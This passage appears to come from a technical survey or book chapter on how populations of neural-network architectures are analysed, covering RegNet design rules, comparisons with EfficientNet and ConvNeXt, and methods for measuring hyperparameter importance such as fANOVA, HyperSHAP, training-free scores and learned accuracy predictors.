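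Comparing winners can also mislead because the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few. In the 2019 study, Radosavovic and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same design space. The larger sample had the lower minimum error in 90 per cent of the repetitions, even though the two samples' error distribution functions were almost the same, with a largest gap of 0.079 (p = 0.60). A published winner may therefore partly reflect the number of designs tried, which papers rarely report.

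Comparing populations can also mislead if one contains larger networks. Two of the 2019 design spaces differed only in the values they allowed for width and similar settings, yet one looked much better. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers reweighted the samples so that both populations had the same distribution of sizes.

They also sampled about 1,000 networks from each of five spaces that architecture searches had used. The DARTS space was the best, while the older NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were clearly worse. One newer space had dropped five operations that the NASNet search never selected, so part of the progress credited to new search algorithms may have come from better spaces. A simple hand-designed space of residual networks matched the DARTS space when the researchers controlled for the number of weights.

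Such a study needs only modest compute on small images. Samples of 100 to 1,000 networks gave stable distributions, and training 500 networks on CIFAR-10 took about 250 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Narrowing the AnyNet space

For RegNet, Radosavovic and colleagues began with a loosely restricted space of networks called AnyNet. Each network has a simple opening layer followed by four stages, each working on a smaller version of the image than the one before. A stage is a run of identical blocks. In the main version, a block consists of a 1 × 1, a 3 × 3 and another 1 × 1 convolution, with a residual link around all three.

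Four numbers describe a stage. The depth d is its number of blocks, up to 16. The width w is its number of channels, with 128 possible values up to 1,024. The bottleneck ratio b is 1, 2 or 4, and the middle convolution of each block has w/b channels, so a ratio above 1 makes it narrower than the rest of the stage. The group width g, which has six possible values, is the number of channels the middle convolution combines at a time. With four stages, there are (16 × 128 × 3 × 6)^4, or about 1.8 × 10^18, possible networks.

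The researchers sampled 500 networks that each needed 360 to 400 million multiply-add operations per image, and trained each for 10 epochs on ImageNet. Training 100 of them takes about as much computation as training one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, so training all 500 took about as much as five of those ResNet-50 runs.

"Designing Network Design Spaces" uses a bootstrap to find good values for a setting such as total depth. A program draws a quarter of the networks at random, with replacement, records the depth of the best one, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the recorded depths is the range likely to contain the best value, and the median is the best single guess.

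Such a range is only a correlation and could mislead, like the skip connections in the earlier invented example. Radosavovic and colleagues therefore turned each pattern into a restriction, sampled a new population of networks that met it, and compared the error distributions.

| Space | Restriction added | Possible networks | Effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyNet A | None | 1.8 × 10^18 | – |
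| AnyNet B | Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 6.8 × 10^16 | Almost none |
| AnyNet C | Same group width in every stage | 3.2 × 10^14 | Almost none |
| AnyNet D | Width never falls from one stage to the next | 1.3 × 10^13 | Much better |
| AnyNet E | Number of blocks never falls | 5.5 × 10^11 | Better |
| RegNet | Widths follow a stepped line | 3 × 10^8 | Better average than AnyNet, equally good best networks |

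The first two steps show what makes no difference, which Woodward counts as part of an explanation. For the next two, the researchers also tried keeping the widths or depths constant or making them fall, which gave much worse networks than letting them rise.

### The width rule

When Radosavovic and colleagues plotted the 20 best networks from AnyNet E, the widths scattered around a straight line. Block j, counting from 0, had a width of roughly 48(j + 1). A real network can't follow such a line exactly, because all the blocks in a stage have the same width. The rule therefore starts with a line and rounds it into steps:

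1. Compute a provisional width uⱼ = w₀ + wₐ·j, where w₀ is the initial width and wₐ the slope.
2. Find the number sⱼ for which uⱼ = w₀·w_m^sⱼ, where w_m is the factor between successive stages.
3. Round sⱼ to the nearest whole number and set the final width to w₀·w_m^(rounded sⱼ).

For example, in a network of 20 blocks with w₀ = 48, wₐ = 16 and w_m = 2, block 5 has a provisional width of 48 + 16 × 5 = 128. Since 128/48 = 2.67 = 2^1.42, s₅ is 1.42, which rounds to 1. The block's final width is 48 × 2 = 96.

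| Blocks | Provisional width | s | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 48–64 | 0–0.42 | 48 |
| 2–5 | 80–128 | 0.74–1.42 | 96 |
| 6–13 | 144–256 | 1.58–2.42 | 192 |
| 14–19 | 272–352 | 2.50–2.87 | 384 |

The rule thus produces four stages of 2, 4, 8 and 6 blocks. Four numbers (depth, w₀, wₐ and w_m) determine the width and length of every stage. With one bottleneck ratio and one group width for the whole network, a RegNet has six free settings, compared with 16 in the original space.

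The researchers measured how far each AnyNet network deviated from its closest stepped line. The best networks all fitted their lines well, and those that fitted badly tended to perform poorly. Sampling only networks that follow this rule gave the improvement in the last row of the earlier table. About 32 random draws were usually enough to find a good RegNet. Two simpler versions, with w_m = 2 or with w₀ = wₐ, did slightly better, but Radosavovic and colleagues left out both restrictions to keep the population varied.

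### What good RegNets share

The researchers then sampled 100 RegNets at each of several computing budgets and trained them for 25 epochs. The best depth was about 20 blocks, or 60 layers, at every budget, although designers usually made larger networks deeper. To check this, the researchers fixed the depth at 20 blocks and trained networks for 100 epochs. These did as well as networks of varying depth at every budget.

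The best bottleneck ratio was 1, which means no bottleneck. Inverted bottlenecks, in which the middle of the block is wider than its ends, did slightly worse. Depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately, did even worse. Both were common in networks for phones. The best multiplier for width from one stage to the next was about 2.5, close to the usual practice of doubling.

One result shows why it was worth testing patterns by intervention. Radosavovic and colleagues found that removing the fourth stage made networks considerably worse, even though the best large RegNets had only one or two blocks in that stage, which suggested it was nearly useless. They noted that other parts of the network might also need to change for three stages to work.

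"Designing Network Design Spaces" developed its rules with small networks, short training and one type of block, so it repeated the comparison with larger networks, longer training, five stages and three other block types. RegNet beat AnyNet E, and AnyNet E beat AnyNet A, every time. This is good evidence that the restrictions transfer as a set, but individual findings were less stable. Without grouping in the middle convolution, for example, a bottleneck ratio above 1 worked better than 1.

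The value of residual links also depended on the population. In the 2019 study, more than 80 per cent of networks with them had errors below 8 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with about 15 per cent of networks without them. Adding residual links didn't improve RegNets whose blocks contained a single 3 × 3 convolution. The RegNet rules may already exclude the networks that would benefit most from them, though the experiments didn't test this.

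### The comparison with EfficientNet

EfficientNet, a leading family of image networks, came from an architecture search and a rule for enlarging the network it found. Radosavovic and colleagues trained EfficientNet and RegNet for 100 epochs with the same simple recipe and tuned the learning rate for each. The table gives ImageNet error in per cent and the time a GPU needed to process 64 images. RegNetY is RegNet with an added component that rescales the channels.

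| EfficientNet | Error | Time (ms) | RegNetY with similar computation | Error | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 24.9 | 34 | 400 million operations | 25.9 | 19 |
| B2 | 23.4 | 68 | 800 million | 23.7 | 22 |
| B4 | 21.2 | 240 | 4 billion | 20.6 | 68 |
| B5 | 21.5 | 504 | 8 billion | 20.1 | 113 |

EfficientNet was more accurate at small sizes and RegNet at large ones. The RegNet with 8 billion operations and without the added component took 94 milliseconds and had an error of 20.7 per cent, making it about five times as fast as EfficientNet-B5 and more accurate.

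The accuracy advantage depends on the training recipe. EfficientNet's designers had reported an error of 16.7 per cent for B5, using longer training and other enhancements. B5 did worse than the smaller B4 under the simple recipe but better in the original results, so the simple recipe probably suits large EfficientNets badly.

The cause of the speed advantage is clearer. A GPU must move the outputs of every convolution through memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In EfficientNets, the number of these outputs grows in proportion to computation, because larger versions use larger images and more layers. In the best RegNets, it grows with the square root of computation. Four times the computation therefore means about four times as many outputs in an EfficientNet but only twice as many in a RegNet. Engineers can apply this explanation to designs outside either family.

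### How far the rules explain accuracy

The RegNet rules are short and correctly predicted that new populations would do better. They also passed several transfer tests, but all of these used ImageNet or ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way. On ImageNetV2, the rankings mostly held, but the gaps between networks shrank.

Radosavovic and colleagues don't explain why widths should follow a line. Part of the benefit of rising widths could come from having more weights, because the experiments on rising, constant and falling widths held computation roughly fixed but not the number of weights. If each stage halves the image's height and width, a convolution in the fourth stage covers 1/64 as many positions as one in the first, so each of its weights takes 1/64 as much computation. A network that is wide in its late stages can therefore have many more weights for the same computation.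 Repeating the experiments with both fixed, using the reweighting method of the 2019 study, would show how much of the benefit remains.

Design choices also interact in ways the rules don't cover. Swish, one of the activation functions in Shazeer's experiments, beat the simpler ReLU in small RegNets but lost to it in large ones. Swish did much better with depthwise convolutions, and Radosavovic and colleagues wrote that the reason was "not at all clear".

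The program sampled and trained the networks, but at each step researchers looked at plots and made the decisions. They noticed that widths rose, thought of describing them with a line, and chose which restriction to try next. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (2022) describes the same division of labour, in which software groups similar architectures on a screen and an expert compares neighbours to work out which components help.

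### What became of the rules

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a vision transformer, a type of network that was overtaking convolutional ones. The result, ConvNeXt, breaks several RegNet rules by using depthwise convolutions and inverted bottlenecks, and by increasing depth from 18 blocks in the smallest version to 36 in the larger ones. It still follows the RegNet rule of increasing width, which doubles at each stage.

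Switching to inverted bottlenecks raised accuracy from 80.5 to 80.6 per cent in the smaller network and from 81.9 to 82.6 per cent in a larger one, while reducing computation. Liu and colleagues compared an inverted bottleneck with an ordinary one, not with the flat block that RegNet favoured, so their result doesn't directly refute the RegNet finding. They also used different settings, training for 300 epochs with heavy alteration of the training images. This recipe alone had raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. The best shape for a block may well depend on the rest of the network and how it is trained.

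ConvNeXt and Swin, a vision transformer, were both more accurate than RegNet. With about 15 billion operations, ConvNeXt reached 83.8 per cent accuracy and Swin 83.5, while a RegNetY with 16 billion reached 82.9.

The original vision transformer keeps the same width and image resolution throughout. Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXts with this uniform shape, and they performed about as well as the transformers. At the middle size, the ConvNeXt reached 82.0 per cent accuracy and the transformer 81.8. Constant width had done badly in AnyNet, but the resolution of those networks fell from stage to stage. The AnyNet population included no transformers or networks of uniform resolution, so its results are not evidence about either.

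### Population studies of language models

Researchers have since sampled populations of language models. Comparing models that companies have already released takes less compute than training new ones, but *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which analyzes released models, warns that their design decisions are intertwined and calls for experiments that vary one decision at a time.

Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, trained more than 200 transformers with 80 million to 3 billion weights. In a transformer, feed-forward layers alternate with attention layers, which pass information between words. Bian and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed at each size and varied two ratios. One is x = d/√N, where d is the width of the signal that runs through the model and N is the number of weights. The other, r, is the number of feed-forward weights divided by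 the number of attention weights. The loss was U-shaped in both, and they fitted it with

L = (a₀ + a₁ log x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ log r + b₂/r) × L_opt

where L_opt is the best loss for a model of that size and amount of training. The slope of the first bracket is a₁/x − a₂/x², which is zero at x = a₂/a₁. From models with up to 297 million weights, they obtained a best x of 0.0078/0.0974 = 0.08 and a best r of 0.0065/0.0063 = 1.03.

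Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B has an x of 0.066 and an r of 4.8, so the formula implies that too few of its weights are in attention. Bian and colleagues trained a model of about 1 billion weights close to the predicted shape. It averaged 57.0 per cent on nine tests, compared with 54.9 for the LLaMA shape, and had the lowest loss of all the shapes they trained at that size. At 3 billion weights, the gain in average score shrank to 0.6 points.

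The formula made a successful prediction for models several times larger than those it was fitted to, but its coefficients change with model size. Fitting it only to models with 1 billion weights raised the predicted best r for a model with 3 billion weights from 1.06 to 1.23, and the model built with the new value had a lower loss. The formula also fitted worse when the data included extreme values of r. Bian and colleagues chose its form because it produces a U-shaped curve, and it doesn't explain why the optimum lies where it does.

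Rules for training settings have similar limits. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits what it calls a universal law for learning rate and batch size, using training runs that included 120 models of 1 billion weights at one setting alone. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a later model, reports that its own fitted law depended strongly on the dataset used to measure the loss and on the form of the equation.

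Researchers have not agreed on a depth for transformers comparable to RegNet's 20 blocks. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) uses 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers to argue that models should be wider rather than deeper. Earlier work found that deeper models predict text better at a given size, though the gains diminish quickly. *DepthBench* (2026) describes a cleaner experimental design for settling such questions, with the same three width-to-depth ratios at each model size from 200 to 500 million weights.

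Researchers have also revisited the bottleneck question in language models, whose feed-forward layers are usually wider in the middle, like an inverted bottleneck. Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, replaced each of these layers with a stack of layers that are narrower in the middle, and used the weights this saved to widen the rest of the model. The resulting models performed comparably to conventional ones at sizes from 113 million to 8 billion weights, although early studies had found narrow middles inferior. At the three largest sizes, the new models needed 8.7 per cent less training computation to reach the same average accuracy.

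*Tapered Language Models* (Bayat, Behrouz and Courville, 2026) tested how width should change with depth, the subject of RegNet's main rule. The researchers divided the layers of a 440-million-weight transformer into three groups and moved feed-forward width between them, keeping the total weights and computation fixed. They compared the resulting models by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Where the feed-forward layers are widest | Perplexity |
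|---|---|
| Early layers | 15.96 |
| Same width everywhere | 16.28 |
| Middle layers | 16.61 |
| Late layers | 17.29 |

The best direction is the opposite of RegNet's, so "make later layers wider" is not a general rule for neural networks. The two results are compatible, because only the inside of the feed-forward layers changed here and a language model doesn't shrink its input from stage to stage.

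A smooth taper from 1.5 times the usual width to 0.5 times lowered the perplexity to 14.44. Bayat and colleagues chose this taper from 15 options on the small transformer, then applied it unchanged to four architectures at two larger sizes. Average accuracy on reasoning tests rose in all eight cases, but always by less than a percentage point.

They also looked for a mechanism by measuring, in GPT-2 models of several sizes, the angle between what each feed-forward layer adds and the signal already passing through the model. Later layers added more of what was already there, which suggests that they would benefit less from extra width. This explanation fits the finding that widening late layers does harm, and it would apply to architectures with different kinds of attention. But the evidence is still a correlation, measured in models of uniform width. A more direct test would be to train models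 whose late layers add more new information and check whether tapering those layers still helps.

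## Measuring which choices account for the results

Every search produces a table of the designs it tried, with each design's settings and score. The RegNet researchers found patterns in such a table mostly by looking at plots. Statistical methods can also divide the variation in scores among the settings to measure how much each choice mattered. Researchers first used most of these methods on hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and later on architectures.

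### Why random search beats a grid

For years, people tuned networks by hand or with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that drawing the values at random usually works better. Bergstra and Bengio attributed this to the score depending mainly on a few of the settings, a property they called low effective dimensionality. With two settings, for example, the score f(x₁, x₂) can be approximated by a function of only one of them, g(x₁).

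Suppose nine trials are used to tune two settings, the learning rate and a penalty on large weights, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A grid could use the values 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 for each setting. Its nine trials would test only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials would test nine different ones.

If only the learning rate matters and the good values fill a single stretch covering a tenth of its range, that stretch can start anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The chance that it contains one of the three grid values is 3 × 0.1/0.9, or 33 per cent. The chance that it contains at least one of nine random values is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61 per cent.

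The grid does better if both settings matter equally. Suppose a good network needs a pair of values inside a square whose sides are a third of each range. One of the grid's nine trials always falls in the square, but nine random trials have only a 65 per cent chance of hitting it (1 − (8/9)^9). So when random search beats a grid in practice, this is evidence that most of the settings matter little.

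Bergstra and Bengio tested this on eight tasks with small images, such as recognising handwritten digits or telling tall rectangles from wide ones. Their networks had seven settings. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

Fitting a surrogate with a separate length scale for each setting showed which settings mattered. The length scale measures how far a setting has to move before the predicted score changes much, so important settings have short ones. Between one and four of the seven settings mattered, depending on the task. The learning rate mattered for every task, the weight penalty for some, and the number of hidden units for another. Tasks with one or two important settings often needed only two random trials to get a reasonable network, while those with three or four needed at least eight.

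Low effective dimensionality therefore explains why one search strategy beats another and predicts which tasks will be easy to tune, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate affects the network so much.

### Splitting the variance

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, put numbers on importance with functional analysis of variance, or fANOVA. The method writes the score f of a configuration θ as a sum:

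f(θ) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(θⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(θⱼ, θₖ) + …

Here f₀ is the average score over all configurations. The main effect fⱼ(θⱼ) is the average score of the configurations in which setting j has the value θⱼ, minus f₀. The interaction fⱼₖ is the average score for a pair of values, minus f₀ and both main effects. V_U is the average square of a component f_U. These averages add up to the total variance V, so V_U/V is that component's share of the variance.

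In an invented example, four networks have the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Learning rate | 4 layers | 8 layers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Average | 88 | 86 | 87 |

The main effect of the learning rate is +5 or −5 points, so its variance is 25. The main effect of the number of layers is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. For the network with 90 per cent accuracy, adding the main effects to the mean gives 87 + 5 + 1 = 93, which is 3 points too high, so the interaction is −3. The interactions for the other three networks are +3, +3 and −3, so the variance of all four is 9. The total variance is 35, of which the learning rate accounts for 71 per cent, the number of layers for 3 per cent and the interaction for 26 per cent.

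Four extra layers raise accuracy by 4 points at the lower learning rate and reduce it by 8 at the higher one. These effects largely cancel in the average, so the number of layers has a share of only 3 per cent even though it matters at both rates. The averages that Lopes and colleagues took over all the cells in NAS-Bench-201 were misleading for the same reason.

The shares of variance that fANOVA attributes to settings also don't indicate whether to raise or lower a setting, as *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out. To find out, a researcher has to look at how the main effect changes across the setting's values.

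A real search tries only a small part of its space, so Hutter and colleagues fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the space into boxes and predicts one score for each box. A program can compute the average scores exactly from the sizes of the boxes, even in a space with 768 hyperparameters.

They checked the method on an algorithm that sorts documents by topic, using existing results for all 288 combinations of three settings. A forest fitted to 100 of them closely matched the true averages. The batch size explained 65 per cent of the variation in perplexity, and its interaction with the rate at which the algorithm forgets old information explained another 18 per cent. But the forgetting rate explained 54 per cent of the variation in running time, and the batch size explained 21 per cent. A setting's importance therefore depends on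 which outcome the researcher measures.

In one case the analysis helped explain why a setting worked. SPEAR, a program for solving satisfiability problems, has 20 options for the rule that chooses the next variable. On software verification problems, choosing variables in the order they were created was clearly the best option, and the reverse order was one of the worst. SPEAR's developer had not known which of the two to prefer. The result helped him realise that the program translating these problems into formulas creates the important variables first.

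If this explanation is right, the rule should lose its advantage when the translation creates variables in a different order, which someone could test. The statistics were a muse in Krenn and colleagues' sense, because a person who knew how the formulas were made supplied the reason. The 20 averages also helped him more than a single share would have, since a share doesn't identify the best option.

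### Results for LSTMs and across datasets

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) combined a variance analysis with a controlled experiment in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and stores information in a memory cell, with gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. The researchers compared the standard design with eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tuned every design separately for each task with a random search of 200 trials, for 5,400 trials in all.

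None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate, which lets the cell clear its memory, reduced accuracy on all three tasks, as did removing the function that limits the cell's output. Removing the input gate reduced accuracy on speech and handwriting but not on music.

Greff and colleagues suggest that the output function matters because the contents of the memory cell can otherwise grow without limit. This would explain why the gated recurrent unit, a related design whose coupled gates keep its memory bounded, works without that function. Removing the function from an LSTM with coupled gates would test the idea, but they changed only one thing in each variant.

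In the fANOVA results, the learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variance on every task, followed by the size of the hidden layer. Momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, accounted for less than 1 per cent. All interactions together accounted for 5 to 20 per cent.

Two choices in the set-up affect these shares. First, the learning rate could vary by a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², while layer size could vary only by a factor of ten. Second, Greff and colleagues multiplied every learning rate by 1 − m, where m is the momentum. Without this adjustment, the total effect of one gradient at learning rate η is η(1 + m + m² + …) = η/(1 − m), which grows with m. The adjustment removes that dependence, so momentum could matter much more in a study that doesn't use it.

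*Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2017) analysed 250,195 runs on 100 datasets to see whether the same settings matter on different data. The runs used three methods that aren't neural networks: support vector machines, random forests and AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For each method, two settings usually accounted for most of the variance in performance. In AdaBoost, these were the maximum depth of the trees and the learning rate.

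They checked the rankings with a further experiment that tuned every setting except one. When they fixed that setting at a good default value, some very important settings looked unimportant, so they repeated the search with the setting fixed at up to ten values across its range and averaged the results. Leaving a setting untuned reduced performance the most for the settings with the largest variance shares.

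Van Rijn and Hutter also collected the values that had worked well on 99 datasets and used them to guide a search on the remaining one. They did this for each dataset in turn, and it significantly improved the search for all the methods, so the patterns carried over to datasets they weren't drawn from. The experiment also showed that an important setting doesn't always need tuning. The minimum number of examples in each leaf of a tree is one of the two most important settings in random forests, but small values nearly always work well, so a user can leave it at a good default even though it accounts for a large share of the variance.

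Sometimes a setting matters because of a property of the data. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of tree depth, which should matter when variables interact but hardly at all when their effects add up. A tree with one split uses only one variable, so even a sum of many such trees can't represent an interaction. A large importance score for depth therefore suggests that the variables interact.

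### How the ranges change the answer

The shares in the two-by-two example depend on which learning rates the search tried. Suppose it had also tried a learning rate of 1, and both networks had failed, with an accuracy of 10 per cent. The learning rate's share would then rise from 71 to 99.5 per cent, although the original four networks would be unchanged. If the search had used only 0.01, the number of layers would account for all the variance.

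Hutter and colleagues therefore also analysed only the good part of a space, by treating every configuration below a chosen standard as if it had just met that standard. This changed the results most for CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on one set of problems. Main effects explained 55 per cent of the variance over the whole space but only 2 per cent among the best quarter of configurations. Most of the original variance came from settings that users should leave at their defaults, because changing them could slow the program but couldn't improve it.

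In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained all 62,208 configurations of a small network four times on each of four datasets, so they didn't need a surrogate. On the protein dataset, the learning rate accounted for the largest share of the variation in results across the whole space. They then took the best configuration and changed one setting at a time.

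| Change to the best configuration | Increase in test error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Batch size from 8 to 16 | 0.4 |
| Learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Width of first layer from 512 to 256 | 2.9 |
| Learning rate constant instead of gradually falling | 5.3 |
| Function in second layer from ReLU to tanh | 33.5 |
| Function in first layer from ReLU to tanh | 39.9 |

Doubling the learning rate hardly changed the results here, while replacing the simple activation functions in the layers made them much worse. The best learning rate was the same on all four datasets, but the best first-layer activation function was ReLU on two and tanh on the other two.

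*Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) found the reverse order, with the number of layers most important over the whole space and the learning rate most important near the best configuration. The two studies used different networks and ranges, so they don't contradict each other. But they make it hard to call the learning rate "the most important hyperparameter" without specifying which part of the space is meant and which hyperparameters it was compared with.

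### Shapley values

Newer methods divide up the improvement in the score instead of its variance. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The method switches the settings from their default to their tuned values one at a time, in every possible order. A setting's Shapley value is the average change in score from switching it, across those orders.

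In the two-by-two example, suppose the default network has a learning rate of 0.1 and 4 layers and scores 86, while the tuned network has a learning rate of 0.01 and 8 layers and scores 94. The task is to divide the 8-point gain between the learning rate and the number of layers.

| Order of changes | Credit to learning rate | Credit to layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate first | +4 (86 to 90) | +4 (90 to 94) |
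| Layers first | +16 (78 to 94) | −8 (86 to 78) |
| Average | +10 | −2 |

The negative value might suggest removing the extra layers, yet the tuned network would lose 4 points without them.

HyperSHAP can also measure tunability, which is how much a user could gain by tuning a setting. For each group of settings, the program finds the best score it can reach by changing only that group. Tuning the learning rate alone gains 4 points, tuning the number of layers alone gains nothing because the program can keep the default, and tuning both gains 8. Each setting's value is the average of what it adds when tuned first and when tuned second, which is (4 + 8)/2 = 6 for the learning rate and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for the number of layers. For the same four networks, the number of layers therefore gets 3 per cent of the variance, a credit of −2 points, or a quarter of the available gain, depending on the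 measure.

Wever and colleagues use another example to show why variance can be a poor guide to tuning. Two settings each add one point to the score at their best value and nothing otherwise. One has two possible values and the other has, say, ten. Their variances are 1/4 and 9/100, so the setting with two values gets 74 per cent of the total variance even though both can add the same amount to the score. Tunability gives each setting one point, or zero if the default is already the best configuration.

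They then analysed a transformer trained to predict text and attributed most of the tuned configuration's improvement over the default to the learning rate. But the learning rate (η) and momentum (m) were equally tunable and had a negative interaction, meaning that tuning one leaves less to gain from tuning the other. The program happened to use the learning rate but could have obtained a similar improvement through momentum. A likely reason is that raising either setting increases the effective step, η/(1 − m).

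Wever and colleagues tested their method on a tuning program they had built so that it couldn't change the most important setting, and the method correctly identified that setting. They also compared HyperSHAP with fANOVA by tuning only the two settings each ranked highest, and HyperSHAP's pairs led to better results. These are useful checks of whether the scores guide tuning, but neither tests an explanation of how a setting affects the network.

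The calculation also takes a lot of compute. With n settings there are 2^n groups, and measuring tunability exactly requires a separate tuning run for each. In practice a surrogate can replace the training runs, but the Shapley values then partly describe the surrogate.

### Scores without training

The architecture predictors that take the least compute don't require training the network. Joe Mellor and colleagues proposed one in 2021, now known as nwot, which measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Many networks contain units that are either on or off for a given input. The program passes a small batch of images through the network and counts, for every pair of images, how many units are in the same state. These counts form a matrix, and the score is the logarithm of its determinant.

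With two images and four units, each image matches itself on all four. If the two images match on three units in one network and on only one unit in a second network, the determinants are 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7 and 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. The second network gets the higher score because it already separates the images better, which might make them easier to classify after training.

A third network has eight units, and the images agree on six of them. It separates the images no better than the first network does, but its determinant is 8 × 8 − 6 × 6 = 28, higher than either of the others. A network can therefore score well by having more units. In NAS-Bench-201, every convolution has its own on-off units, so adding convolutions should raise the score.

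In *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) plotted nwot, a training-free score, against accuracy for the cells in NAS-Bench-201. The cells clustered by number of convolutions, and clusters with more convolutions had higher scores. Another training-free score, jacov, had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy among cells with one convolution but no correlation among cells with five. Such scores are therefore least useful for comparing cells with many convolutions, which are the ones a search most needs to rank.

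Kadlecová and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which most training-free scores predicted accuracy less well, on average, than simple measures such as the amount of computation a network needs. A score that mostly reflects the number of convolutions also fails on tasks where convolutions don't help. The scores correlated poorly with performance on the TransNAS-Bench-101 tasks, where the number of convolutions again correlated with nwot but not with performance.

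### Simple features and shared credit

Kadlecová and colleagues then used such simple properties directly. Their features include how often each operation occurs, how many edges enter or leave a node, and the lengths of the shortest and longest paths through a cell that use only certain operations. For example, a shortest path of one over skip connections means a single skip connection joins the cell's input to its output. In all three benchmarks they tested, a random forest trained on 1,024 networks predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy better from these features than from the training-free scores. Its predictions were most accurate when it used both the features and the scores.

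Each feature describes something a person can see in the cell, unlike a training-free score. Some features were also consistent with earlier findings. For autoencoding, the most important feature was the shortest path over skip connections, which fits the results of Lopes and colleagues.

The list of important features changed with the search space, even when the images stayed the same. Node degrees mattered for predicting CIFAR-10 accuracy in NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, but weren't among the top features in NAS-Bench-201, where jacov ranked first. Kadlecová and colleagues concluded that a search space's design greatly affects performance prediction. A feature's importance may therefore reflect the rules for building cells as much as how images are best processed.

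Correlated features make the rankings even harder to interpret. Kadlecová and colleagues measured the value of each group of features in NAS-Bench-201, first by adding one group at a time to the training-free scores. Node degrees helped most. They then included all the groups and removed one at a time, and accuracy fell most when they removed the shortest paths. Removing the operation counts made little difference, perhaps because the forest could recover the same information from other features.

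So the operation counts could appear unimportant in this test even if the operations themselves strongly affect accuracy. A Shapley value divides credit between correlated features by a fixed rule, but it doesn't show which of them causes the score. In the earlier invented example, where every third layer came with a skip connection, a Shapley value could give the skip connections credit that belongs entirely to the layers.

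### Predictors meant to find causes

In a small training sample, a useless feature may appear mainly in good networks. An ordinary predictor learns to rely on that feature and then misjudges bad networks that also have it. *CARL* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a predictor designed to deal with this problem.

CARL converts each architecture into a list of numbers and learns to split it into a critical part and a redundant part. It then combines the critical part of one architecture with redundant parts from others. It trains its predictor to rank these combinations by the true accuracy of the architecture that supplied the critical part, which discourages the predictor from using the redundant part.

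Trained on 0.5 per cent of the cells in NAS-Bench-201 (about 78 networks), CARL ranked the whole space with a Kendall's tau of 0.656, compared with 0.590 for the best competing method. Without the two parts of the training objective that handle redundant features, its tau fell to 0.601. Separating out those features therefore improves prediction from very small samples. With 0.1 per cent of NAS-Bench-101 (about 420 networks), CARL's tau was only 0.002 higher than the best competitor's.

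Ji and colleagues call the combinations interventions, but they exist only as numbers inside the predictor, and nobody built or trained the corresponding networks. The researchers considered combining parts of real architectures but rejected this because the result might not be a working network and the critical parts are hard to identify in advance.

The training method also assumes that the redundant part of a network doesn't affect accuracy, which an intervention would have to test. It assigns each combination of a critical and a redundant part the accuracy of the network that supplied the critical part. The assumption fails when features interact, as skip connections and convolutions do. The critical features that CARL identified do agree with patterns from earlier work, such as frequent convolutions in good cells and too much pooling in bad ones.

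A researcher could easily test CARL's ratings in NAS-Bench-201 by changing an operation that CARL rates as redundant, looking up the new cell's accuracy in the table, and then doing the same for an operation that it rates as critical. If the ratings identify causes, changing the critical operation should affect accuracy far more. Wan and colleagues ran this kind of check on their importance scores by disabling operations and retraining the networks.

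Transfer is also difficult for predictors trained on much more data. In *ONNX-Net*, Qin, Auras and colleagues (2025) collected 649,596 trained networks from several search spaces, described each one as text, and trained a language model to predict accuracy from the description. They then left each space out of training in turn and tested how well the model ranked its networks. The table gives Kendall's tau.

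| Search space | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.772 | 0.529 |
| NATS-Bench (includes NAS-Bench-201) | 0.788 | 0.390 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 0.691 | 0.508 |
| hNAS-Bench-201 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
| einspace | 0.477 | 0.301 |

The ranking got worse for four of the five spaces. For NATS-Bench, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 89 to 70 per cent. This is still well above chance, so some of what the model learned applies across spaces. But much of its accuracy came from regularities within each space, and its weights don't provide a rule that a person could apply to a new space.

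### Two routes to a learning-rate rule

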